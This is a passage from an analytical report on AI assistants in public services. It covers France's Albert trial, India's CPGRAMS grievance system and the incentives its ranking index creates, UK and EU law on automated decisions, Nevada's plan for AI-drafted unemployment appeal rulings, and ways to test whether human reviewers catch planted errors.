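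These testers were very different from counter staff. About 86% belonged to category A, the top grade of the French civil service, and 35% managed other people. About 71% of their requests asked the assistant to produce something, such as a text or a table, and 28% asked for information, explanation or advice. Counter staff mostly give answers of the second kind, and DITP did not measure how often the assistant got those right.

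DITP tested the quality of 33 volunteers' written work. Each volunteer did one of two tasks without the assistant and the other with it, and two independent markers graded the results out of 20.

| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Mark without AI | Mark with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to a chain of emails | 21 min | 19 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summary of a six-page document | 33 min | 28 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

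The gains are modest and come from tasks where the volunteers had the source text in front of them. DITP also warns against generalising from so few people. Of those who wrote the summary unaided, 89% thought AI would have saved them time, but the measured saving was only about five minutes out of 33.

### What helped and what got in the way

The most common obstacle among DITP's testers was a lack of confidence in the answers, followed by not knowing which functions suited their job. Only 155 of 1,139 respondents reported no particular obstacle. In the final survey of the economic ministries, 76% named possible errors as a risk of the tool. At most a quarter named worse service for the public, perhaps because most of these officials seldom deal with the public.

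Checking also took up some of the time saved. One manager told the evaluators that the assistant saved no time in general because managers have to validate everything. DITP uses the term "supervision debt" for the extra work of verifying, correcting and approving what the AI produces. An adviser at a counter has to do that work while the visitor waits, so she has more reason to skip it than an official writing a note does.

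Experience with the assistant may help people check its answers. DITP found that 43% of beginners used it for only one kind of task, and suggests that this can limit their ability to compare and control its results. In the same month, the government published the *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), in which DINUM encourages officials to experiment and says they needn't be experts to begin. This is sensible advice for someone summarising a note, but it suits a France Services adviser less well. Her experiments would involve real people's claims, and she most needs to know the benefit well enough to doubt a wrong answer.

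Cunéo and colleagues expect the most from tools built for a particular job, provided that staff help to develop them. They report that gains appear only after a period of learning and adjustment, and warn of a "graveyard" of prototypes that never became working services. The obstacles they list include digital departments running projects without the senior managers responsible for the service, and administrations each building their own tools without sharing them. France Services is especially exposed to both problems because its advisers need correct documents from several administrations at once, and the digital directorate that builds the tool doesn't write those administrations' rules.

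The inspectors also recommend that users help evaluate the gains, that administrations discuss AI with staff representatives, and that monitoring continue for as long as a tool is in use. Users' evaluations would be valuable at France Services because they are the ones who learn, weeks later, whether the advice worked.

Even if Albert performs poorly, withdrawing it could lead advisers to open a consumer chatbot instead of going back to the official website. Their employer would then have no control over the chatbot's sources and probably no record of the exchange. Cunéo and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of public officials may use AI without permission, although the survey behind the figure covered only local authorities. In DITP's survey, 56% of testers used outside AI tools less often at work thanks to the official assistant, but 57% still thought that other generative AI met their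 needs better.

David Amiel, the minister responsible for the civil service, proposed a second attempt at France Services, with a trial of a new assistant in some centres from autumn 2026, according to an AFP article carried by Boursorama. He opened negotiations with the unions first, and his office hoped for an agreement by the autumn. Luc Farré, who leads the civil-service branch of the union Unsa, wants a guarantee that humans stay in control throughout the process, while the CGT union wants no job cuts. An agreement could also set how much time advisers get to open the sources and how they report wrong answers, so that this time complaints reach DINUM with the question, the draft and the cited page attached.

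## India: grievance officers and scheme lookup

India's government runs a national portal for complaints about public services, the Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS). A person whose refund, pension or farm payment has not arrived can complain there, and a grievance officer has to investigate and reply. A grounded assistant could plausibly speed up this work, but so far the AI in CPGRAMS mostly helps people file complaints and helps officials analyse them. Unlike the Los Angeles caseworkers, grievance officers can often open the complainant's file and sometimes have the power to fix the problem. They work to a deadline, and the government ranks ministries partly on whether they meet it.

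### From complaint to closure

People can complain on the website, through an app, by post or at a Common Service Centre, a local outlet where an operator helps people use government services online. The system excludes some subjects, such as cases before the courts. Each category of complaint has an assigned officer, and software now sends complaints straight to that officer instead of relying on staff to forward them by hand. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS)* (2026), the system had more than 111,000 grievance officers in 2025 and 109,125 in June 2026.

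The officer has 21 days to close a complaint, cut from 30 in August 2024. She is supposed to close it with an action-taken report, which tells the complainant what she did. A call centre then phones people to ask whether the problem is solved. Anyone dissatisfied can appeal to the ministry's appellate authority, which has 30 days to decide.

The Department of Administrative Reforms and Public Grievances, which runs CPGRAMS, reports every month on the central ministries. These figures come from its July report, published by the Press Information Bureau (2026):

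| Central ministries | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 196,133 | 220,909 |
| Complaints closed | 199,968 | 216,827 |
| Complaints pending at the end of the month | 78,793 | 83,866 |
| Appeals received | 32,269 | 19,778 |
| Appeals closed | 32,256 | 24,312 |

From January to July, the ministries closed about 1.3 million complaints and received about 211,000 appeals, roughly one for every six closures. The report doesn't explain why appeals fell so sharply in July, but it mentions that the call centre was moving to a new multilingual service that month. If fewer people got a call, fewer may have been prompted to appeal.

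Central ministries took 13 days on average to close a complaint between January and mid-July, down from 157 days in 2014, according to Asianet Newsable's *Grievance disposal time cut to 13 days, over 15.2 lakh received* (2026). States and Union territories, which handle their own complaints on the same portal, are further behind. Mint's *India's public grievance backlog swells despite record complaint disposal* (2026) put their backlog at 216,032 complaints at the end of June, about 26% more than in December.

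Officers' workloads vary widely. In July the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity number, had 41 officers for 6,227 new complaints, or about 150 each. The income tax board had 4,305 officers for 5,034, or just over one each. An Aadhaar officer, with about seven new complaints every working day, would gain a lot from a tool that drafts replies but would have little time to check the drafts.

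### What the AI does now

The newest tool is Samadhan Didi, a chatbot the government launched on 30 May 2026. People can speak or type a complaint in any of 22 Indian languages, and the chatbot chooses the ministry and category (News On AIR, *Union Minister Jitendra Singh Launches AI-Enabled CPGRAMS Voice Chatbot ‘SAMADHAN DIDI’*, 2026). It can also ask for missing details. Bhashini, the government's language technology platform, transcribes and translates the speech.

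Officials announce several other functions alongside Samadhan Didi, so readers can easily mistake plans for working tools. The Press Information Bureau's August 2026 account lists the features planned for NextGen CPGRAMS, the next version of the portal.

| Function | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registering complaints by voice | In use, through Samadhan Didi |
| Choosing the ministry and category | In use in Samadhan Didi; also on the list for NextGen CPGRAMS |
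| Sending a complaint to the assigned officer | In use, based on a map of officers' responsibilities |
| Translating officers' replies | In use, through Bhashini |
| Finding patterns in complaints | In use |
| Escalating overdue complaints automatically | Planned |
| Checking whether a closed complaint was resolved | Planned |
| Suggesting replies to officers | Not on the list |

Officials can also search complaints by meaning (semantic search), as a grounded assistant searches its documents. But none of the tools in use or in the published list of plans drafts an answer from the results.

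Better classification would still be useful. When the department read a sample of complaints in the labour ministry's "Recruitment" category, it found that most were instead from people whose former employers were withholding final pay or certificates. A chatbot that asks what happened may sort such cases better than a complainant choosing from a menu. But a person who didn't choose the category is less likely to notice that it is wrong, and may find out only when an office replies that the matter is outside its jurisdiction. The government does not appear to have published figures on how often Samadhan Didi chooses the right category.

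In June 2026 Jitendra Singh, the minister responsible for CPGRAMS, announced a hybrid model that he called "AI plus HI", where HI stands for human intelligence. Asianet Newsable's report of his press conference doesn't specify how tasks are divided between the AI and humans.

### A farmer whose payments stopped

Suppose a farmer in Bihar complains that her payments from PM-KISAN, a central income-support scheme for farming families with land, stopped after several instalments. The April report, also from the Press Information Bureau (2026), counts 152,102 complaints about stopped instalments between 2022 and 2025, more than in any other category it analyses.

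For this farmer's complaint, a grounded assistant could find the rules on who qualifies and what a beneficiary must do to keep receiving payments. It could also find similar complaints, show how officers resolved them, and draft a reply in her language with links to the rules. An officer who rarely deals with PM-KISAN would otherwise need some time to put all this together.

None of it would reveal why this farmer's money stopped. The department's review of PM-KISAN complaints found several possible causes, and each requires a different check:

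| Possible cause | What the officer has to look at |
|---|---|
| The farmer's electronic identity check is incomplete, or the bank or portal hasn't processed it | Her status on the scheme's portal and at the bank |
| The link that directs payments to her bank account is inactive | The bank's record and the national payments record |
| Her name differs between Aadhaar and the land register | Both entries |
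| The system has wrongly flagged her as a duplicate because relatives share the land | The other claims on the same land |

An assistant without access to these records would probably pick the cause that appears most often in its documents. It might draft a reply telling the farmer that her identity check is incomplete and that she should finish it at a Common Service Centre, and cite a genuine rule requiring the check. But if the real cause is a false duplicate flag, she will travel to the centre, perhaps pay the operator, and still receive nothing. The officer wouldn't catch the mistake by opening the citation, because the reply is wrong about the farmer, not the rule.

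The officer also has to choose the remedy. She may need to get the flag removed, ask the bank to restore the payment link, or establish whether the farmer is owed the missed instalments. A central officer can't do all of this, because states and districts verify land records. The French officials who drafted replies to online comments also had to add facts from the user's file, but a reply is often enough for a comment about poor service, while the farmer also needs to get her money.

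Earlier cases are a risky source for an assistant. The agriculture department usually responds to these complaints with a standard message forwarding them to the state government. The April report found the same farmers complaining repeatedly, and concluded that closing complaints this way doesn't reliably restore payments. An assistant that searched past replies would find thousands of these messages, all attached to closed complaints, and might treat forwarding as the solution. It should use only cases in which the complainant confirmed receiving the payment.

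Forwarding may also just move her to a longer queue. Mint reported that Bihar had 13,659 complaints pending on the portal at the end of June, and that 10,698 of them were more than 21 days old.

The department's reviewers reported that, in a related group of complaints about the approval of farmers' documents, the satisfied complainants were those for whom officials had checked the facts, explained the position clearly and actively helped. An assistant could save an officer time on the explanation, which she could then spend checking the facts, but the tool would not make her do so.

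### What a fast closure earns

At his press conference in June, Singh said that the government had concentrated on closing complaints and had achieved high closure rates, but that people often remained dissatisfied. The call centre's results support this. Of 177,787 people who gave feedback on central ministries between January and April, 57% said their complaint was resolved. About 76% of those were satisfied, which is only about 43% of everyone who gave feedback. The government's headline satisfaction rate for the first half of 2026 is also 76%. If it is calculated the same way, it covers only people who said their complaint was resolved, not everyone who complained.

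The July report gives many examples of complaints that were closed without being resolved. Officials closed complaints about airline refunds without anyone confirming that the passenger had received the money. India Post Payments Bank customers wrote that their accounts were still frozen after their complaints had been marked resolved. In some provident-fund cases, the recorded action was an email to the employer. These findings come from samples of about 50 complaints per category, all with feedback, so they don't show how common such closures are overall. But the department has little reason to exaggerate problems in its own system.

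All of this happened without a tool that writes replies. Such a tool could make the problem worse because the department's monthly index ranks ministries without measuring whether their replies are correct. The index scores ministries out of 1. Its largest single weight, 20.25%, is for the share of complaints closed within 21 days with an action-taken report. Favourable feedback and a low rate of appeals each count for 15%.

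A simplified calculation shows what these weights reward. Suppose an officer can either send a wrong reply on time or a right reply late. Assume that the right reply satisfies the complainant, who doesn't appeal, and that the wrong reply leaves him dissatisfied, with a probability *a* that he appeals. Counting only these three items, and treating each complaint as contributing its share:

- Right but late: 15 for satisfaction + 15 for no appeal = 30
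- Wrong but on time: 20.25 for the timely report + 15 × (1 − *a*)

The two options score equally when *a*, the share of people who appeal after getting a wrong reply, is 0.35. Below that, the ministry scores better by sending a wrong reply on time than by sending the right one late. The index also has a smaller item for average speed, which would further favour the quick reply.

The actual appeal rate seems to be near this threshold. From January to April, ministries received appeals against about 18% of the complaints they closed, while about 57% of people who gave feedback were dissatisfied or said that their problem wasn't resolved. If that feedback was typical and only dissatisfied people appealed, about three in ten dissatisfied people did. So the index gives roughly the same score to a prompt wrong reply and a late right one. A reply that is both prompt and right would score 50.25,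 so a ministry with enough staff still has a good reason to investigate, and the danger is greatest where officers can't reply both promptly and correctly.

The telecommunications department came second of 44 large ministries and departments in July. It closed 88% of its complaints on time with a report, but it received appeals against 22% of the complaints it closed, and only 12% of the feedback on it was favourable. That last figure is unusually low because the July index used only feedback that people submitted online, and those unhappy with how their complaint was handled are probably more likely to submit it. Still, the department's ranking shows how far speed can make up for poor feedback.

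The requirement for an action-taken report is meant to stop officers from closing complaints without showing what they did, and it seems to affect the scores somewhat. The agriculture department closed 4,821 complaints on time in July, but only 723 counted as closed with a report. Today, an officer who wants credit for the rest has to write something, and a reader can usually recognise an empty reply. A language model could write a specific, courteous report for each complaint in seconds. Each report would mention the farmer's village, cite the right rule, and look as though someone had investigated. An officer with a queue and a deadline would have little reason to read it closely before sending it.

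The index ranks ministries, not individual officers, and managers probably differ in how hard they push their staff to meet the deadline. Nobody appears to have measured whether Indian officers would send drafts without reading them. But the Los Angeles caseworkers followed most wrong suggestions even though they had no deadline and no reward for speed.

The planned check on closed complaints might help. It is supposed to identify those that officers closed by transferring them or without solving the problem. A program that reads only the text of the reply could catch "forwarded to the state government", but would probably miss a fluent false account of an investigation. To catch that, the check would need evidence from outside the reply, such as a record that the bank had credited the payment. The same evidence could be a condition for closing the complaint.

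### What an appeal can correct

An appeal works best when the complainant can easily see the failure. The farmer can tell that the money hasn't arrived without knowing the rules. If he appeals through CPGRAMS, a second official has to look at the case. A caseworker's client in Los Angeles lacks that safeguard when wrong advice stops her from applying.

It works much less well when the reply is wrong but believable. If the officer's draft says the farmer doesn't qualify because the land is in her late husband's name, she may accept it. She has no practical way to find out that the rule has an exception or that the officer never opened her file.

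Even people who know that their problem remains may not appeal. In April the call centre asked 203 people about complaints to the agriculture department, and only 77 said their problem had been resolved, even partly or late. The department closed 3,718 complaints that month but received only 163 appeals. Many dissatisfied people who did not appeal presumably gave up or filed a new complaint, as the repeat filings suggest. A new complaint starts another 21-day clock and, once closed, counts as another success. The Press Information Bureau's April report also describes people filing three or four complaints in a row about provident-fund payments before anyone solved the problem. A ministry may therefore receive few appeals because complainants are satisfied or because they are discouraged.

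An appeal can also extend the farmer's wait to more than seven weeks if the officer takes her full 21 days and the appellate authority takes its full 30. The average appeal took 21 days this year, but 34 ministries and departments averaged more than the permitted 30.

A second review is useful only if it is independent. Borrowers who complained about home loans told the department that they sometimes got the same reply again after appealing. If the appellate authority used the same assistant with the same documents, it would probably get much the same draft and might take the agreement as confirmation. When an appeal concerns a machine-drafted reply, the second official should start from the farmer's records and see the first draft only after reaching a view.

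### Agents who match people to schemes

CPGRAMS handles complaints about public services. Other intermediaries, such as the social enterprise Haqdarshak, help people find out what they could claim. Haqdarshak trains local people, many of them women, as field agents. An agent visits a household and enters details such as age, income, occupation and family members in an app. The app lists the government schemes for which the household seems eligible and the documents needed. The agent can also help with the application, often for a small fee.

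This kind of tool uses fixed rules to match people to schemes. Suppose a state pension is open to widows aged 40 or over with a family income below a set limit. Staff write these as three conditions, and the software lists the pension only if all three are true. The government's myScheme website works similarly. People answer questions about themselves and get a list of schemes. ASHABot, an assistant for India's community health workers, instead uses a language model to write answers from a set of documents.

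Fixed rules avoid the missing-fact problem in the medical-travel example, because the software can't apply an income limit until someone enters an income. The same answers always give the same result, and a supervisor can see which condition excluded a family.

But somebody has to translate each scheme into conditions and update them when the rules change. If an income limit rises and the app still uses the old one, it will wrongly exclude every family with an income between the two, in every village where agents use it. Some conditions, such as whether a person is too ill to work, don't reduce to a yes or no. The results also depend on the accuracy of the details entered. A household with irregular earnings may not know its annual income, so the agent has to estimate it, and the app will treat her estimate as a fact.

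A language model could still help before and after the match, by turning a spoken description into answers for the form or explaining in the local language why a family doesn't qualify. The agent should read the extracted facts back to the family before the rules run, because a misheard age could produce a wrong result that looks as authoritative as a right one.

Common Service Centre operators do similar work at a counter. India has more than 500,000 of these centres, and their operators help people with a wide range of government services. They also file complaints on CPGRAMS, but they registered only 9,475 in July, about one for every 50 centres. An operator who files complaints so rarely can't be expected to know the grievance categories well, so Samadhan Didi may be more useful to her than to an experienced user.

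Matching someone to a scheme doesn't ensure that they get paid. The farmer in Bihar qualifies and would pass an eligibility check, but her problem is a database flag that neither the agent nor the app can see. Agents who earn a fee for each application also have a milder version of the grievance officer's incentive, since they may receive the fee before anyone knows whether the application succeeded. However, an agent who lives in the same village has to face the family if the money never arrives.

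## When a human decision counts as human: UK and EU law, and Nevada's benefit appeals

In every case so far, a person stands between the tool and the public. Data protection law in the United Kingdom and the European Union gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, so whether those rights apply depends largely on what the person in between does. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products, instead sorts tools mainly by their purpose. Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, in which a model drafts the ruling and an official signs it, is a hard case for both approaches. Neither applies in Nevada, but the plan shows what each would require.

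### The British test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules cover only significant decisions, meaning those that have a legal effect on someone or affect them to a similar degree, such as granting or refusing a benefit.

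Under the old rules, an organisation could leave such a decision to a machine only if the person consented, a contract made it necessary or the law authorised it. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, explains that the Act keeps conditions like these only for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health. For decisions that use other data, an agency needs only an ordinary legal basis and four safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it, let her contest it, and have a human review it if she asks.

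Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* criticised the change because, for most data, it removed people's existing protection against significant decisions made by computer alone. Shoosmiths points out that agencies now have less reason to involve a person before the decision, which they used to do to stay outside the ban, and that some may offer a human review only afterwards.

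The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention" in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making). Involvement is a person's part in making the decision, while intervention is a review on request after a machine has made it. An official who notices a mistake before the decision is made spares the client a wrongful refusal. A later review helps only a client who suspects a mistake and asks for the review.

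Many benefit decisions use health data. The claim for medical travel, for example, involves disability benefits and trips to a clinic. A British agency could still automate such a decision if the law authorised it and the decision met a condition of substantial public interest.

### What a reviewer needs

The Act doesn't spell out what makes involvement meaningful, though it requires anyone judging the question to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also settle particular cases by regulation, if Parliament approves. The most detailed reading so far is in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March. It expects the reviewer to:

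- assess the decision at a point when this can still change the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand how the system works, what it produces, and its limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision. Checking a sample isn't enough, because the remaining decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement either, so a caseworker who types in a client's details and passes on whatever appears on the screen has had no meaningful part in the decision.

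One of the draft's examples is less demanding than its list. A clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but the example leaves out how long the manager spent reviewing the data and whether she asked the employee for an explanation.

The five criteria also omit time. The ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task. It also calls for independent reviewers and a log of when they overrule the AI and why. An Indian grievance officer with 150 new complaints a month might have the knowledge and authority to disagree with a draft but not enough time to review it properly.

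The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the regulator plans to use the guidance in writing a statutory code on AI. Courts will have to take that code into account.

A decision does not count as human just because the tool behind it is called "decision support". The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many described their tools as support for human decisions, but the ICO concluded that often nobody was meaningfully involved. Public agencies may well make the same mistake, since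 they describe their assistants in the same terms.

### SCHUFA and the official who follows the score

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR still contains the general restriction that Britain has relaxed. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless they have explicitly consented, a contract makes the decision necessary or the law authorises it.

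The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this article in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and supplies this score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It gave her only general information about its method and argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

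The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score it hadn't calculated, while SCHUFA would owe her no explanation.

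By this reasoning, a tool's proposal in a benefits office could count as the decision even though an official signs the letter. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the tool is making the decisions, because officials may agree with its proposals because they are right. It depends on whether the officials would have noticed a wrong proposal.

The SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, but Austrian courts have considered the same issue within a single agency. Austria's public employment service had software that forecast jobseekers' chances of finding work, and advisers used the forecast when deciding what support to offer. Shoosmiths lists the controls that persuaded the Austrian court that such decisions weren't solely automated. They include training advisers to make their own assessment, routine scrutiny of the results, discussing the outcome with the jobseeker, record-keeping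 and a right to independent review. An agency could have all of these sensible controls and still not know how often its advisers catch a wrong forecast.

British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. One entry covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, are meant to use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's introductory text gives unemployment benefits as an example. A tool falls under this entry even if an official reviews every result.

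There is an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence the decision. It can apply to a tool that:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Act lists indexing and searching files as examples of preparatory work, so search tools may qualify for the exemption. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Under the GDPR, profiling includes automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation or health. A tool that uses a client's earnings and illness to work out whether she qualifies for a benefit therefore probably profiles her, even if its supplier calls the output a preparatory note.

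The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Los Angeles researchers noted that warnings alone may do little.

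An agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. The original Act separately required all organisations using AI, high-risk or not, to ensure that staff understood it well enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing that requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such training.

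The high-risk duties were due to apply to benefit systems from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. Until then, European claimants' main protections against officials who sign decisions carelessly are Article 22 and national administrative law.

### Three tools, three sets of rules

Three kinds of tool could deal with the claim for medical travel. The first only finds the rule, the second drafts advice for a named client, and the third recommends whether to grant her claim. The law would likely treat them as follows.

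| Tool | UK GDPR | EU GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the rule | No decision about a person | No decision about a person | Probably not high-risk |
| Drafts advice for a named client | Probably not an automated decision if the adviser assesses the draft properly | The same, unless the authority that decides the claim relies heavily on the draft | High-risk if used by or for a public authority to evaluate eligibility |
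| Proposes to grant or refuse the claim | Solely automated unless the official's involvement is meaningful | The same, and a proposal that officials routinely follow may itself be the decision | High-risk, even if an official signs |

Advice is the hardest to classify. The ICO defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what someone does or engage their rights. If the 67-year-old is advised not to claim, she could lose as much money as if she had been refused. If the adviser reads out the AI's draft without checking it, a lawyer could argue that the client has been subject to a solely automated decision. The counterargument is that she is still free to claim.

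The AI Act's treatment of advice also depends on who gives it, even though a wrong draft would cost the client the same money either way. A tool that assesses visitors' eligibility at a state-backed France Services counter could easily be high-risk. The same tool at Citizens Advice, a charity, would probably fall outside the high-risk entry unless the charity used it on a public authority's behalf.

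Everyday use can also move a tool from one row to the next. A caseworker who adds her client's age, income and illness to a question about the rules is asking for an assessment. Under the AI Act, an organisation that repurposes a tool so that it becomes high-risk can take on the supplier's duties. An agency that told staff to settle eligibility questions with a general assistant would risk taking on those duties.

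### Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) decides unemployment claims and hears appeals against its decisions. In 2024 it had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Few people have the legal knowledge to work as appeals referees, the officials who hold the hearings and write the rulings, so the department couldn't clear the backlog by hiring alone.

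Nevada began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). In the design described there, the referee holds the hearing by video and software transcribes it. The model compares the transcript with past cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. The referee verifies the findings and the cited law before issuing the ruling. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) identifies the method as RAG over the department's own information. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the model can recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, so this is a tool of the third kind.

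The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, from March 2026, gives the fullest account of the safeguards. The referee must sign off on each ruling, and two state workers are involved in the process. The contract requires nine out of ten of the model's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. Data must stay in the continental United States, and the state controls the encryption keys. Claimants don't have to give consent.

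DETR tested the tool on old appeals. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said both faults had been fixed, but teaching the model to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected. The department had spent about $1.1 million of the project's total price of $2.6 million.

Accounts of whether referees already use the tool conflict. In May 2025 the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, told Route Fifty that work that used to take a referee hours "now takes five minutes". Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, claimed that decisions took up to 75% less time. Yet ten months after Stanfield's interview, The Nevada Independent reported that disappointing accuracy had prolonged the rollout and that the department planned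 to start using the tool "in the coming weeks". *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column in the same outlet, states that DETR has rolled out the tool but describes no ruling on a live appeal.

No public record appears to show the tool in routine use, so it is best treated as a plan. The savings claimed in 2025 may come from tests or projections, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform.

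### Would the referee's signature be enough?

The referee would do well on most of the ICO's criteria. She knows the law, can reject the draft, and sees it before it affects anyone. She also ran the hearing, so unlike Caddy's supervisor, she has heard the people involved directly and can notice if the draft misrepresents them.

The main weakness of her review would be the time available for it. Stanfield expected the check to take three to five minutes, while a spokesperson in 2026 gave a figure of 10 to 30 minutes. A complicated hearing can last five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, its transcript would be about 45,000 words long and take three hours to read at 250 words a minute. In five minutes, she could read the draft and glance at the cited law. She would notice that a document had been omitted only if she remembered it. Omitted documents were one of the two faults found in testing.

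Review time also limits how much time the department can save. Officials said the tool needs about five minutes for a ruling, so with the longer review, an appeal would take 15 to 35 minutes to process after the hearing. They estimated that this work takes from 10 minutes to several hours without AI. The tool would therefore make a three-hour case much quicker but a 10-minute case slower. To avoid losing time on its simplest appeals, the department would have to cut the review below its own estimate or leave those appeals to referees alone.

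If the tool just met its 90% target and the department used it on 10,000 appeals, roughly its backlog in 2024, about 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees caught 80% of those, 200 claimants or employers would get a wrong ruling; if they caught half, 500 would. Referees should do better than the Los Angeles caseworkers did, because they know the law and have heard the case, but nobody knows how much better. Nobody knows how many wrong rulings referees write unaided either, so it's impossible to tell whether 200 would be an improvement.

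Under British law, the same procedure could produce human decisions on a quiet day and automated ones on a busy day. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the draft could count as the decision if referees usually signed it without much thought. The AI Act would treat the tool as high-risk from the start and require the department to tell claimants about it. Bryan Driscoll, the workforce consultant who wrote the opinion column, says it is unclear whether claimants in Nevada will be told.

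Driscoll also points to *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court decision that set the due process test American courts use in benefit cases. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrongful loss and the government's interest in efficiency. The error rate after the referee's review would be direct evidence of that risk, but DETR doesn't appear to have published it.

### Green's objection to human oversight

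Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies rely on people for tasks that the available evidence suggests they do badly, such as judging an algorithm's quality and knowing when to overrule it.

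Green also objects that the requirement legitimizes tools that an agency could not otherwise defend. Officials can point to the human reviewer when critics raise a tool's errors, so they feel less pressure to fix the tool or to ask whether they should use it. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the reviewer, who had the least say in buying the tool.

Nevada's plan fits this description closely. Its 90% accuracy target seems tolerable because a referee checks the drafts; few people would accept a machine that wrongly decided one appeal in ten on its own. But the published accounts of testing cover the model's accuracy and give no figure for how many wrong drafts referees catch. Driscoll adds that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts may come to look like a bottleneck in a system built for speed. State senator Skip Daly worries about habit: "You get used to it, and then you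 get comfortable with it."

The evidence that people defer to machines is mixed. In experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The Los Angeles caseworkers also ignored many correct suggestions. How well people oversee a tool seems to vary with the task and the setting, which is the best reason to think an agency can improve that oversight.

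### Testing the reviewers

An agency can then design, measure and, if it fails, change its oversight as it would any other part of the system. In its toolkit, the ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. Nevada could use its old appeals for this. The department could mix sound drafts with ones that cite the wrong law or leave out a document, and count how many of the flawed drafts the referees sign.

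Referees who catch every planted error may still miss others. If they catch all n, their true miss rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/n, which is about 10% for 30 planted errors and 5% for 60. Referees who know they are being tested will probably also read more closely than usual. The department would get a more realistic result by slipping test drafts into ordinary work over several months and intercepting any signed drafts before they reached a claimant. In tests based on old appeals, referees would also lack their memory of the hearing, so some tests should use recent cases they heard themselves.

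Green would probably welcome such a test. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, then submit their case for public review and approval. He disagrees with defenders of human oversight mainly over who has to prove what, and when. The British test and the AI Act both require reviewers to have suitable training and authority, but neither expressly requires an agency, before relying on those reviewers, to measure how many errors they catch.

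Testing before use, as Green recommends, seems right for a tool that proposes decisions on people's income. DETR could run the test before the first live ruling, and it would cost little compared with the $2.6 million project. If referees missed too many planted errors, DETR could lengthen the review, have referees record their own conclusion before they see the draft, or use the tool only to find the relevant law. Even if the test went well, Nevadans might not want a model to draft these rulings. Senator Dina Neal intends to put that question to the legislature with a new AI oversight bill in 2027.

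## Who answers when official advice is wrong

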